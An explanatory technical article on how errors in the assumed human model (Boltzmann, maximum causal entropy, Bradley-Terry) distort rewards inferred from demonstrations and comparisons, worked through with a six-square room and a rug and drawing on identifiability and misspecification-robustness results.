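# How errors in the assumed human model affect rewards inferred from comparisons and from demonstrations

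## How rewards are inferred from demonstrations and from comparisons

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do or prefer. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to every step an agent can take in an environment. An optimiser then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. People can write reward functions by hand, but they often do it badly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even putting a peg into a hole using camera images requires a non-trivial reward function, and most useful tasks are harder to specify.

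Learners commonly infer rewards from demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is a record of the actions a person took, and inferring the reward the person was pursuing from those actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. A comparison is a person's statement of which of two behaviours they prefer. To infer a reward from either kind of evidence, the learner needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the reward. Papers on inverse reinforcement learning call this a behavioural model. The learner uses it to infer the reward from the person's choices.

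### A room with a rug

In a simple example, a robot moves through a room of six squares, arranged in two rows of three. It starts in the bottom left corner, and its goal is the bottom right corner. The square between them has a rug that the owner wants kept clean. Each square is a state. In each state the robot takes an action, which is a move to an adjoining square, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Every move succeeds in this room, so those probabilities are all 0 or 1.

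Let the reward be 10 for the step that reaches the goal, −4 for a step onto the rug and 0 for any other step. The episode ends at the goal. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the return of a path is the discounted sum of its rewards. With γ = 0.9, the two-step route over the rug has a return of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The four-step detour along the top row has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the detour is better.

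A Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for such problems, consists of states, actions, transitions, a starting point, a reward and a discount. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. At the start, Q is 7.29 for the move up and 5 for the move onto the rug. The value of a state, V(s), is the highest Q-value in that state. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which at the start is 0 for the move up and −2.29 for the move onto the rug.

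### The likelihood of a demonstration

The simplest human model assumes the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that the person only takes actions with the highest Q-value. Under this model, a single action can rule out a reward function entirely. If the person steps on the rug once, every reward function under which the detour is strictly better has probability zero.

Boltzmann choice is more forgiving. The person takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

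```
P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))
```

The rationality coefficient β is the inverse of a temperature. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person's behavior approaches optimality. In the room, with β = 1, the person first moves up with probability 0.91 and onto the rug with probability 0.09. With β = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its moves. For the detour at β = 1, this is about 0.54.

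Gleave and Toyer describe a third model, maximum causal entropy, as the most popular formulation in 2022, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still builds on it. The demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with weight 1/β. The resulting choice rule looks like the Boltzmann one, but "soft" values replace the Q-values:

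```
P(a | s)     = exp(β (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)))
V_soft(s)    = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q_soft(s, a))
Q_soft(s, a) = expected value of R(s, a, s') + γ V_soft(s')
```

This demonstrator favours places where a slip does little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller who takes a slower direct train because they could miss a connection on the faster route. The difference is slight in the room, where at β = 1 the first move is up with probability 0.93 instead of 0.91.

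All of these models contain a planner, which is what matters most for the effect of errors. Computing Q for the move up requires working out what a good agent would do from the top row, and that depends on the transition function, the discount factor and the rewards on squares the person may never have visited. For each trial reward, the algorithm in Gleave and Toyer's primer explicitly solves the planning problem, compares how often the resulting policy and the demonstrator meet each feature of the environment (rug, goal), adjusts the reward to reduce the difference, and plans again.

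### The likelihood of a comparison

In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched two short clips of behaviour and marked which they preferred, or that the two were equally good, or that they could not tell. The clips show segments, stretches of states and actions that can be short or as long as a whole episode. With G(A) for the return of segment A, the usual human model is

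```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(β G(A)) / (exp(β G(A)) + exp(β G(B)))
                    = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (G(A) − G(B))))
```

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since a difference in Elo points predicts how often one player will beat another. The curve that turns a difference in value into a probability is called the link function, and in Bradley-Terry it is logistic. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes the model as the common choice. The 2017 experiments summed rewards without discounting, which assumes that people do not care when things happen in a clip.

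Show someone the full detour and the full rug route, and the model predicts (with β = 1 and γ = 0.9) that they prefer the detour with probability 0.91. That equals the Boltzmann demonstrator's chance of moving up first, because both routes continue optimally after the first step. Now cut the clips to one step each, so that the choice is between a move up and a move onto the rug. The gap in return is 4, and the predicted preference rises to 0.98. The advantage of the better move was only 2.29, because the rug is also the quick way to the goal, but the comparison formula has no term for what comes after the clip. It needs no transition function and no rewards for squares outside the clips, and it does not assume that the person could find a good route unaided. (Planning returns if people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions lower the best achievable return, as *Models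 of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes.)

### One choice rule, two sets of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit both kinds of evidence into one scheme. A person picks an option c from a choice set C, and does so noisily in favour of reward:

```
P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ over c' in C of exp(β r(c'))
```

The set of options C contains the two segments on the screen in a comparison, and every trajectory the person could have produced in a demonstration, though nobody lists these trajectories. The scheme also covers other kinds of feedback if a translation step turns each option into robot behaviour. For instance, pressing the off switch counts as choosing the trajectory in which the robot stops over the one it was about to carry out.

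For demonstrations, maximum causal entropy reduces to this formula, with whole trajectories as the options, if transitions and the starting state are deterministic and there is no discounting. It does not when chance is involved. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that a demonstrator cannot choose a trajectory in advance when part of it depends on chance, and they treat a demonstration as a series of choices among actions. Gleave and Toyer show that keeping the trajectory formula and simply multiplying in the transition probabilities produces a model of a person who takes a risky shortcut as though they could choose the good outcome. The choice-set view still works if the options are actions and Q-values replace r, a variant that Jeon and colleagues allow for.

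The size of the choice set also affects how much the learner can infer from one piece of evidence. As β goes to infinity, the formula becomes a set of constraints requiring the chosen option to have at least as much reward as every other option in C. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this in a gridworld with a rug and a goal. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal rules out rewards that favour the rug but doesn't constrain the value of the goal. A demonstration of the good path also rules out rewards on which the goal is bad, because some of the paths the person could have taken never reach it. The additional information therefore comes from the options the person didn't choose, and the learner has only assumed what those options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit choice set is risky because nobody observes it and the learner may get it wrong.

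### Ways for the human model to be wrong

Misspecification is any difference between the assumed human model and the process that produced the data. A misspecified learner still infers a reward that would have produced the same choices if the human model were true, so the model's errors about the person can end up in the reward. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever eliminate misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains, and they note that real human data differ observably from data simulated with the standard models.

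The errors that matter enter the two likelihoods at different points.

| What the learner has wrong | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of noise | β multiplies the gaps between Q-values | β multiplies the gap in return |
| Shape of noise | Action probabilities do not follow the exponential rule | The link function is not logistic |
| Discount factor | γ alters Q-values through the planner | γ alters only the weights of steps inside the segments |
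| What the person judges by | Something other than expected return, for instance because the person dislikes risk | Regret, for instance, in place of return |
| Systematic mistakes | The person plans badly in the same way every time, though the learner assumes (noisy) optimality | The person misjudges the same sort of clip every time |
| What the person knew | The person believed in different transitions | The person missed or misread part of what happened |
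| What the person could choose | Some trajectories were beyond the person, or never came to mind | Little room for error, as the learner showed the pair |

The rows overlap in practice. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, that is, steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, which makes them abandon their own plans. A learner could treat this behaviour as a wrong discount factor or as a systematic mistake.

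### Many rewards fit the same data

Even with a correct human model and unlimited data, more than one reward function may fit equally well. Whether that is a problem depends on how those reward functions differ.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s', where Φ can be any function of the state that is zero where episodes end. If Φ is 4 on the rug and 0 elsewhere in the room, a step onto the rug gives a reward of −0.4 instead of −4. A step off the rug gives 4 less than before, so the last step of the rug route gives 6. The return of that route is −0.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5, the same as before. Along any path to the goal, the added terms in the return cancel except for the one that depends on Φ at the start, which is the same for all paths from there. Every Q-value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the advantages don't change.

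S'-redistribution moves reward between possible next states without changing the expected reward, which requires some randomness in the environment. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a step right from the start reaches the rug half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A reward of −4 for reaching the rug and 0 for staying has an expectation of −2, and so does a reward of −2 for both outcomes. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both rewards. The term also covers arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that never happen.

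Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant. A reward function's policy ordering is its ranking of all policies by expected return. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions have the same policy ordering exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows how much of the reward could be inferred from infinite data of each kind. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy demonstrator determine the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which is enough to order policies correctly. Demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator determine less about the reward. Any rug penalty above 1.71 makes the same moves optimal in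 every square of the room, so a learner who sees only optimal detours cannot distinguish a penalty of 2 from one of 200.

Noisy comparisons can determine the reward more fully than noisy demonstrations. If people compare segments of every length, including single steps and empty clips, the data determine the reward of every possible transition. For example, the shaped reward above lowers the predicted preference for the one-step move up over the one-step move onto the rug from 0.98 to 0.60, but it does not change a demonstrator's behaviour. If people compare only whole episodes, the data again cannot rule out potential shaping, provided that Φ is the same in every starting state.

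Actual datasets contain less information than that. The 2026 preference paper describes segments of one fixed length, so under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding a constant to every reward changes no predicted preference. But in a task that ends at a goal, adding a constant can change the best behavior. If the reward for every step in the room increases by 3, the robot does best to wander forever instead of reaching the goal.

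These results depend on the noise in human choices. If a person errs more often when two options are close in reward, the frequency of the errors shows how large the difference is. The learner uses the assumed noise model to convert that frequency into a reward difference. Noiseless comparisons give only an order of trajectories, which Skalse and colleagues show is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. The guarantees also hold only in the environment that produced the data. Two rewards that differ by an S'-redistribution, which is harmless in that environment, can lead to entirely different behaviour under different transitions.

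### Measuring the error in a reward

Because many differences between rewards are harmless, the distance between their parameters is a bad measure of error. R and 2R rank all policies the same way, however far apart they are. 0.001R and −0.001R are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Parameter distance is more defensible when the reward is a weighted sum of a few fixed features and the experimenter has also fixed the scale, but few learned rewards meet both conditions.

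Comparing policy orderings avoids the problem, but only shows whether two rewards order policies the same way, not how much they differ. The STARC distance, introduced in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), measures the size of the difference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version that first replaces each reward with the one of smallest Euclidean length among all rewards that differ from it by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. It then divides each replacement by its length and halves the Euclidean distance between the two results. The STARC distance lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 exactly when the policy orderings agree. The distance between R and 2R is therefore 0, while the distance between R and −R is 1, unless all policies are equally good under R.

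Two bounds support the use of the STARC distance. If someone switches from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the learned reward, the true return they lose is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the difference between the best and worst true returns. Some switch of this kind always loses at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, up to constants that depend on the environment, though a distance of 0.1 does not mean a loss of ten per cent.

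Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also tested STARC distance on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. Its correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures. Estimates of STARC distance from samples can be inaccurate. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a copy that differed only by shaping was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2, when the correct distance was 0. The estimates still put the candidate rewards in the expected order.

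Most experiments instead report performance loss, which is the true return given up by optimising the inferred reward. Many papers call this regret, which is easily confused with the regret of a segment. Performance loss is what a user would notice, but measuring it requires a full optimisation, it mixes errors in the reward with failures of the optimiser, and it usually tests the reward at a single policy. In the room, learning a rug penalty of 2 when the true penalty is 200 causes no performance loss, because the best route is the same. If the middle square of the top row were blocked, a robot optimising the true reward would never step on the rug, while one optimising the learned reward would go straight across it.

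## A formal test of robustness applied to both data sources

A wrong human model does no harm if the learner still infers a reward that ranks policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023) turned this idea into a formal test in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved results only for demonstrations, but their definition applies to any kind of data, including comparisons.

### When a wrong model is harmless

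The framework defines a human model as a function f that takes a reward and returns data. For Boltzmann demonstrations, f(R) gives the probability of every action in every state. For comparisons, it gives the probability, for every pair of segments, that the person prefers one to the other. A second function, g, describes how the real person produces data. If the true reward is R*, the learner receives g(R*) and searches for a reward R_H with f(R_H) = g(R*). The model is misspecified when f and g differ. The framework assumes unlimited data, so the learner receives exact probabilities.

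The test also needs a standard for when two rewards count as equivalent. Skalse and Abate use two standards. The strict one is that both rewards give the same policy ordering, and the looser one is that both have the same optimal policies. Given one of these, f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. For any data that g can produce, some reward makes f produce the same data.
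3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and g are different functions.

The first condition is the main requirement. It must hold for every reward the person might have and every reward the learner might infer, so a single bad inference violates it. The second condition excludes data that no reward could explain under the assumed model, because what a learner infers from such data depends on details of its algorithm that the framework leaves out. The fourth condition only restricts the word "misspecification" to cases where the assumed model is wrong.

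The third condition requires that the assumed model work when it describes the person correctly. In their longer 2024 article, Skalse and Abate explain that this condition rules out uninteresting edge cases. Without it, a model could leave the reward highly ambiguous for some dataset and still pass the test, because the actual person never produces that dataset.

Lemma 2.1 shows that a failure of robustness can persist when the data is processed further. Suppose f and g satisfy the second condition but f is not robust to g, because two non-equivalent rewards have f(R₁) = g(R₂). Then h(f(R₁)) = h(g(R₂)) for any further processing h, so h∘f is not robust to h∘g either. For example, if a learner draws a wrong conclusion from the exact percentage of people who prefer each segment, it can draw the same wrong conclusion from a list of majority verdicts.

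Lemma 2.2 describes exactly which errors a model tolerates. If f satisfies the third condition, f is robust to g exactly when

```
g(R) = f(t(R))   for every reward R
```

where t is some transformation that turns each reward into an equivalent one, and g is not simply f again. In other words, the person must behave just as the model predicts, but for a harmlessly altered reward.

For the proof, first suppose f is robust to g. By the second condition, for each R there is a reward t(R) with f(t(R)) = g(R), and by the first condition t(R) is equivalent to R. Conversely, suppose g(R₁) = f(t(R₁)) and the learner infers some R₂ with f(R₂) = g(R₁). Then f(R₂) = f(t(R₁)), so R₂ is equivalent to t(R₁) by the third condition, and therefore to R₁.

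To find out which errors a model f tolerates, one therefore lists the transformations that keep rewards equivalent and works out what data f gives after each. If equivalent rewards must order policies the same way, the transformations are potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. If they only need to have the same optimal policies, more transformations are allowed, since one can pick any new value for each state and then any rewards that agree with those values, as long as the same actions remain best.

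### What each model of a demonstrator tolerates

Skalse and Abate apply this method to the three standard models of a demonstrator.

| Theorem | Assumed demonstrator | What must survive | Errors tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Boltzmann | Optimal policies | Any behaviour that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most |
| 3.2 | Boltzmann | Policy ordering | A wrong β, and nothing else |
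| 3.3 | Optimal | Either | None |
| 3.4 | Maximum causal entropy | Policy ordering | A wrong weight on unpredictability, and nothing else |

The result for β follows almost directly from Lemma 2.2. Shaping and S'-redistribution don't affect a Boltzmann demonstrator's choices, so scaling is the only transformation on the list that changes the data. Someone with β = 2 and reward R acts exactly like someone with β = 1 and reward 2R. The true β can even vary with the reward, for instance if people take more care when the stakes are high.

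Theorem 3.1 tolerates many more errors in the human model but guarantees much less about the inferred reward. In the room with the rug, an owner might concentrate at the start and then lose focus. At the start they move up 95 per cent of the time. In the middle of the top row they continue right half the time, turn back a quarter of the time and step down onto the rug a quarter of the time. The best move is still the most common one in every position, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 correctly infers that the detour is the best route.

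The rest of the inferred ordering is wrong. The learner infers an advantage gap of ln 19 = 2.94 from a split of 95 to 5 per cent, and a gap of ln 2 = 0.69, or 0.56 after two steps of discounting, from a split of 50 to 25 per cent. Under the inferred reward, stepping onto the rug therefore lowers the return by 2.94 at the start and by 0.56 from the top row. The true reductions are 2.29 and 3.24. If the robot could not finish the detour, it would go up, along and down across the rug for a return of 4.05, when going straight across would have given 5.

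The condition that people choose the best action most often also excludes some sensible people. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator can violate it because it values having several good options. Suppose one door leads to a corridor with a single exit worth 1, and another leads to a hall with ten exits worth 0.9 each. The corridor is the better choice, but with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the soft Q-values are 0.9 for the corridor and 0.9 × (0.9 + ln 10) = 2.88 for the hall, so the demonstrator picks the hall 88 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice would therefore infer that the hall is better.

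By Lemma 2.2, errors in the maximum causal entropy model leave the optimal policies intact exactly when the person acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies as their true reward. Skalse and Abate could not turn this condition into a simple, intuitive property of behaviour.

The optimality model fails for a different reason. The full set of optimal actions in every state determines which policies are optimal and nothing else about the reward, so any change in that data changes the inferred optimal policies. Even if the person is perfectly optimal, the model can't recover the policy ordering. In the room, there are at most 1,323 ways to mark one or more moves as best in each square, but infinitely many possible policy orderings.

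Theorem 3.1 requires the demonstrator to take every action sometimes, as a Boltzmann demonstrator does, but there are some actions that real people never take. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never occurs as a very unlikely one, in which case the result should still hold. A wrong discount factor or transition function is more serious, because none of the three models is robust to either.

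All of this is pass or fail. A model that gets two nearly equal policies the wrong way round fails the strict test just as badly as one that inverts the whole ordering. (The 2024 article adds a version that asks only for a small distance between the rewards.)

### The same test for comparisons

The result for comparisons follows from Lemma 2.2 and what Skalse and colleagues proved about the extent to which comparisons determine the reward. It is not a theorem in either paper.

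Let f be the Bradley-Terry model on returns, and let people compare possible segments of every length. These comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, so the third condition holds and Lemma 2.2 applies. The next step is to work out what scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution do to the return of a segment. Scaling multiplies it by some c > 0. Shaping adds γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start) for a segment of n steps, since the terms in between cancel. S'-redistribution adds an adjustment to each step, and these adjustments average to zero over the possible outcomes of each action. The learner therefore recovers the right policy ordering exactly when the person's choices have the form

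```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (S(A) − S(B))))

S(A) = c G(A) + γⁿ Φ(end of A) − Φ(start of A) + L(A)
```

Here β is the learner's assumed value, and L(A) is the discounted sum of the zero-average adjustments. The three kinds of error have natural readings:

- The factor c is a wrong β, as with demonstrations.
- The terms in Φ describe a viewer who gives credit to a clip that ends somewhere promising and takes credit away from one that starts somewhere promising. For instance, someone who values being on the rug at 4, because it is next to the goal, judges clips by the shaped reward from the earlier example. The learner infers that shaped reward, and every policy keeps its place. (Judging by regret is the special case where Φ is the optimal value function.)
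- The term L(A) describes a viewer who judges the attempt and not the luck. On the slippery floor, this viewer may take off 2 points for a step towards the rug whether or not the robot gets there.

Comparisons of whole episodes tolerate fewer kinds of error in the human model. No episode ends partway, so Φ matters only at the start. A viewer may mark a robot down for starting in an easy position, and the learner will still get the ordering right. If all episodes start in the same place, the only errors tolerated are a wrong β and the adjustments for luck.

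Comparisons tolerate three kinds of error and Boltzmann demonstrations tolerate one, but this is weaker evidence for comparisons than it looks. If a demonstrator pursues a shaped reward, their behaviour doesn't change, so there is no misspecification for the learner to tolerate. Comparisons can tolerate shaping only because shaping affects them. In general, a model can tolerate some misspecification when its data determine more about the reward than the user needs. Skalse and Abate remark in the 2024 article that less ambiguous models should be less robust, but their own lemma suggests the opposite. It shows that a model that passes the third condition tolerates no misspecification exactly when its data determine no more than the equivalence class.

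Noiseless comparisons of segments are much worse. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments, any change to the rewards that preserves their order and leaves zero at zero also preserves the order of all segments, even if the best policy changes. The third condition then fails, so the noiseless model isn't robust to anything in those environments. If people instead compare gambles over whole episodes and prefer the one with the higher expected return, the learner recovers enough to order policies even without noise.

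With the looser standard, the return model allows people to judge by the return of any reward that has the same optimal policies as their own. A viewer may exaggerate the rug penalty from 4 to 200, for example. But there is no counterpart to the permissive Theorem 3.1, and preferring the better segment more often than not isn't enough. Suppose a viewer is right 70 per cent of the time about every pair, however large the gap. If A is better than B, and B better than C, then odds of 7 to 3 on both pairs imply odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, or 84 per cent, but the viewer still prefers A only 70 per cent of the time. No reward produces these data, so the second condition fails, and the framework can't tell us what the learner will infer.

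### Errors that leave a trace

A demonstrator who is right 70 per cent of the time in every state causes no such trouble. In fact, if the reward is unrestricted, a Boltzmann learner can fit any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action. Skalse and Abate mention this in a footnote, and one can write the reward down directly:

```
R(s, a) = (1/β) × log( P(a | s) / P(most common action in s | s) )
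```

The most common action in each state gets a reward of 0 and all the others get less, so a person who always takes the most common action gets a total reward of 0 from any starting state. Every optimal value is then 0, every Q-value equals the immediate reward, and the Boltzmann rule reproduces the original action probabilities exactly. This works for any β, any discount factor and any transition function. The maximum causal entropy model can also reproduce these probabilities, with R(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s), which makes every soft value 0.

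The model's fit therefore does not show whether the model is right. A distracted owner, a tired one and one who misunderstands the floor plan all behave in ways the model can explain perfectly. Counting the unknowns confirms this. The room has twelve moves across five squares, and the action probabilities in each square must sum to one, so seven of them are free. There are also twelve rewards, and shaping makes five of them irrelevant, which again leaves seven. The rewards can therefore fit the probabilities exactly, with no data left over to check the human model.

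Comparisons among three or more segments give more probabilities than the Bradley-Terry model has free values. Among n segments there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with its own probability. The model derives all of these probabilities from n scores, and only the differences between scores matter, so it has at most n−1 free values. For three segments, that means three probabilities and two free values, and for ten, 45 and 9. If the segments share steps, there are even fewer free values, because each segment's return must equal the sum of its step rewards.

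Here is the case of three segments with numbers. The segments are complete routes through the room:

- the detour, with a return of 7.29;
- the quick route straight across the rug, with a return of 5;
- the slow route, which goes up and along the top row, then down onto the rug and across to the goal, with a return of 4.05.

Suppose that most people prefer the correct route in every comparison, but how reliable they are depends on what they have to weigh up. Both rug routes are dirty, so people need only notice which is faster, and 90 per cent prefer the quick one to the slow one. The detour and the slow route take equally long, so people have to notice the rug, and 70 per cent prefer the detour. Between the detour and the quick route, people have to trade cleanliness against time, and 60 per cent prefer the detour.

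Under Bradley-Terry, the log odds of preferring one option to another are β times the difference in return, so they must add up along a chain of comparisons. The observed log odds are 0.41 for the detour over the quick route and 2.20 for the quick route over the slow one. The log odds for the detour over the slow route should therefore be 2.60, a probability of 0.93, but the observed probability is 0.70. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting model predicts probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 for these pairs, compared with the observed 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. With 140 independent answers in total, a standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5 per cent level would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting this discrepancy.

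This kind of check catches errors that depend on the pair, such as reliability that varies with how similar the clips are, but it misses any error that gives each segment a consistent wrong score. If everyone overrates clips in which the robot moves smoothly, the Bradley-Terry model fits their answers perfectly, provided the reward function is flexible enough to include smoothness. The check also needs closed loops of comparisons. If people only compare the first segment with the second and the second with the third, two free values fit two probabilities exactly. The same is true of a language-model dataset with one pair of answers per prompt, unless the learner makes an assumption about how scores carry over between prompts.

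Bradley-Terry can also fit well when no human has judged the answers. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the model fits exactly if the winning and losing answers to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times likelier the winning source is to produce it than the losing source. A developer who has a strong model write all the winners and a weak model write all the losers will see a perfect fit, whichever answers people would have preferred. They suggest suspicion when the winner is an edited version of the loser, since the two are then not independent, but concede that independence may be difficult to test in high-dimensional data such as text.

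Demonstrations can also reveal a wrong human model if the learner restricts the reward. If the reward in the room can depend only on the rug and the goal, the learner has two free values to fit seven probabilities. But if the fit is poor, either the human model or the list of features may be wrong. Most practical learners restrict the reward in some way, so the two data sources differ less in practice than in theory. Skalse and Abate show that their positive results carry over almost unchanged when the reward is restricted, though some of the negative ones can disappear.

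### What a misfitting comparison model learns

A learner doesn't stop when no reward fits. It minimises its loss anyway, and Pukdee and colleagues work out where that leads. For each pair, let p be the true probability that people prefer A to B, and q the probability that the model predicts. Up to constants that don't depend on the reward, the usual Bradley-Terry loss on unlimited data equals

```
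Σ over pairs {A, B} of  w(A, B) × [ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]
```

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly q predicts data that follow p. It is zero only when p and q are equal. The weight w(A, B) is the share of all comparisons that involve that pair. The learner therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the truth, called the KL projection of the truth onto Bradley-Terry models. Which model is closest depends on which pairs people compared.

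If some reward fits every pair and the comparisons connect all the segments, the weights make no difference in the limit. If no reward fits, the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong. The table below shows how much this can matter for the three routes. People's preferences never change, and 60 per cent of people prefer the detour to the quick route. Only the share of questions about that pair changes, with the remaining questions split equally between the other two pairs.

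| Share of questions that compare the detour with the quick route | Inferred score of the detour minus that of the quick route (β = 1) | Predicted preference for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| One third | 0 | 0.50 |
| One tenth | −0.59 | 0.36 |
| None | −1.35 | 0.21 |

With equal shares, the quick route and the detour tie. With fewer direct comparisons, a robot that optimises the inferred reward drives over the rug, although most people would choose the detour over that route. This happens because the quick route beats the slow one by a wide margin, while the detour beats the slow one by a narrow margin. Under Bradley-Terry, this indirect evidence implies that the quick route is better than the detour. The last row has the worst inference of the four and the only perfect fit.

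More data of the same kind doesn't correct a wrong human model. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated comparisons among 16 items. The preferences followed Bradley-Terry in one condition and broke it in the other, in a way that left the projection unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the projection in both conditions. The average error in the predicted preferences fell from 0.069 to 0.028 in the first condition, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 in the second. The experiment confirms that the learner approaches the projection, but it can't show that the projection is a good reward, because the experimenters chose the distortion so that the projection would equal the intended scores.

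Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real preference datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose questions. Accuracy ranged from 74 per cent for a dataset with many safety-related comparisons to 82 per cent for the dataset the test questions came from. They attribute part of the difference to how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test. The datasets also differ in their prompts and labellers, so the figures don't isolate the effect of choosing different pairs.

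A model's loss can also be near its minimum while its ranking is wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider model classes that can give only nearly equal scores to the two items in certain pairs, as they argue neural networks do with near-synonymous answers. For such a pair, a model that scores everything at zero has almost the lowest loss available but fails to rank the pair correctly. Their proof puts all the data on one such pair, so the result describes a worst case and doesn't predict what happens in ordinary training.

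This weighting is a drawback, but with comparisons the learner can control it, for example by asking people more often to compare the detour with the quick route. The same arithmetic applies to demonstrations once the reward is restricted and no longer fits exactly, but there each state is weighted by how often the demonstrator visited it. If a careful owner rarely goes near the rug, errors there carry little weight, and the inferred reward may be wrong about the rug.

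## Small errors of unknown form

A researcher who checks a human model against held-out choices may find that its predictions are off by only a percentage point or two, but usually won't know what form the remaining error takes. The test in the previous section doesn't apply, because it needs a full description of how the person differs from the model. The question is whether a small error in the model, whatever its form, always leads to a reward that is only slightly wrong.

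Two groups disagree about how much small errors matter when rewards are inferred from demonstrations. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that better human models will generally give better rewards, while Skalse and Abate, in their 2024 paper on sensitivity, conclude that very mild errors can be ruinous. Their theorems are compatible, though, and most of both arguments also applies to comparisons.

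### A spike that nobody would notice

Hong and colleagues represent the reward with parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely under its model of the person. They measure the error in that model by the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's. The strict version of this measure is the largest divergence over all states and all values of θ, while a milder version is the average divergence over the states the person visits, at the true θ only. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

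Their Theorem 2 is the bad news. Take any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset. However small a divergence one allows, even in the strict version, some demonstrator stays within it, has every action in the dataset as their most likely one, and has true parameters far from the inferred ones. The distance is at least half the greatest distance between any two allowed values of θ. (The printed theorem puts the half on squared distances, but the proof only supports it for plain distances.)

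In their example, the person makes a single choice. They pick a number a between 0 and 1 and get a reward of a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), so low numbers earn more when θ is near 0 and high numbers earn more when it is near 1. The learner assumes Boltzmann choice. The actual person also follows that model, except that if θ is below 0.001, they choose numbers in an interval 10⁻¹² wide around 0.99 a billion times more often than the model predicts. If such a person chooses 0.99 and the learner sees only that choice, it infers a θ near 1 when the true θ is near 0. The divergence between the person and the model is about 0.012.

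This person picks a number in the interval about once in 1,700 choices. The observed action is "most likely" only in that it has the highest probability density, and a learner with thousands of observations would infer a θ close to 0. Hong and colleagues accept that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice. It also needs infinitely many possible actions. A comparison has only two possible answers, so there is no probability density that could spike, and a divergence of 0.012 on a pair can move the probability of either answer by at most 0.08. The same limit applies to demonstrations with a handful of discrete actions.

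### When the error stays in proportion

The good news is Theorem 3:

```
E ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖²  ≤  (2/c) × average KL(person ‖ model)
```

The expectation on the left is over datasets, and the average on the right is the milder measure of model error. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c. The likelihood then has a single peak that isn't too flat.

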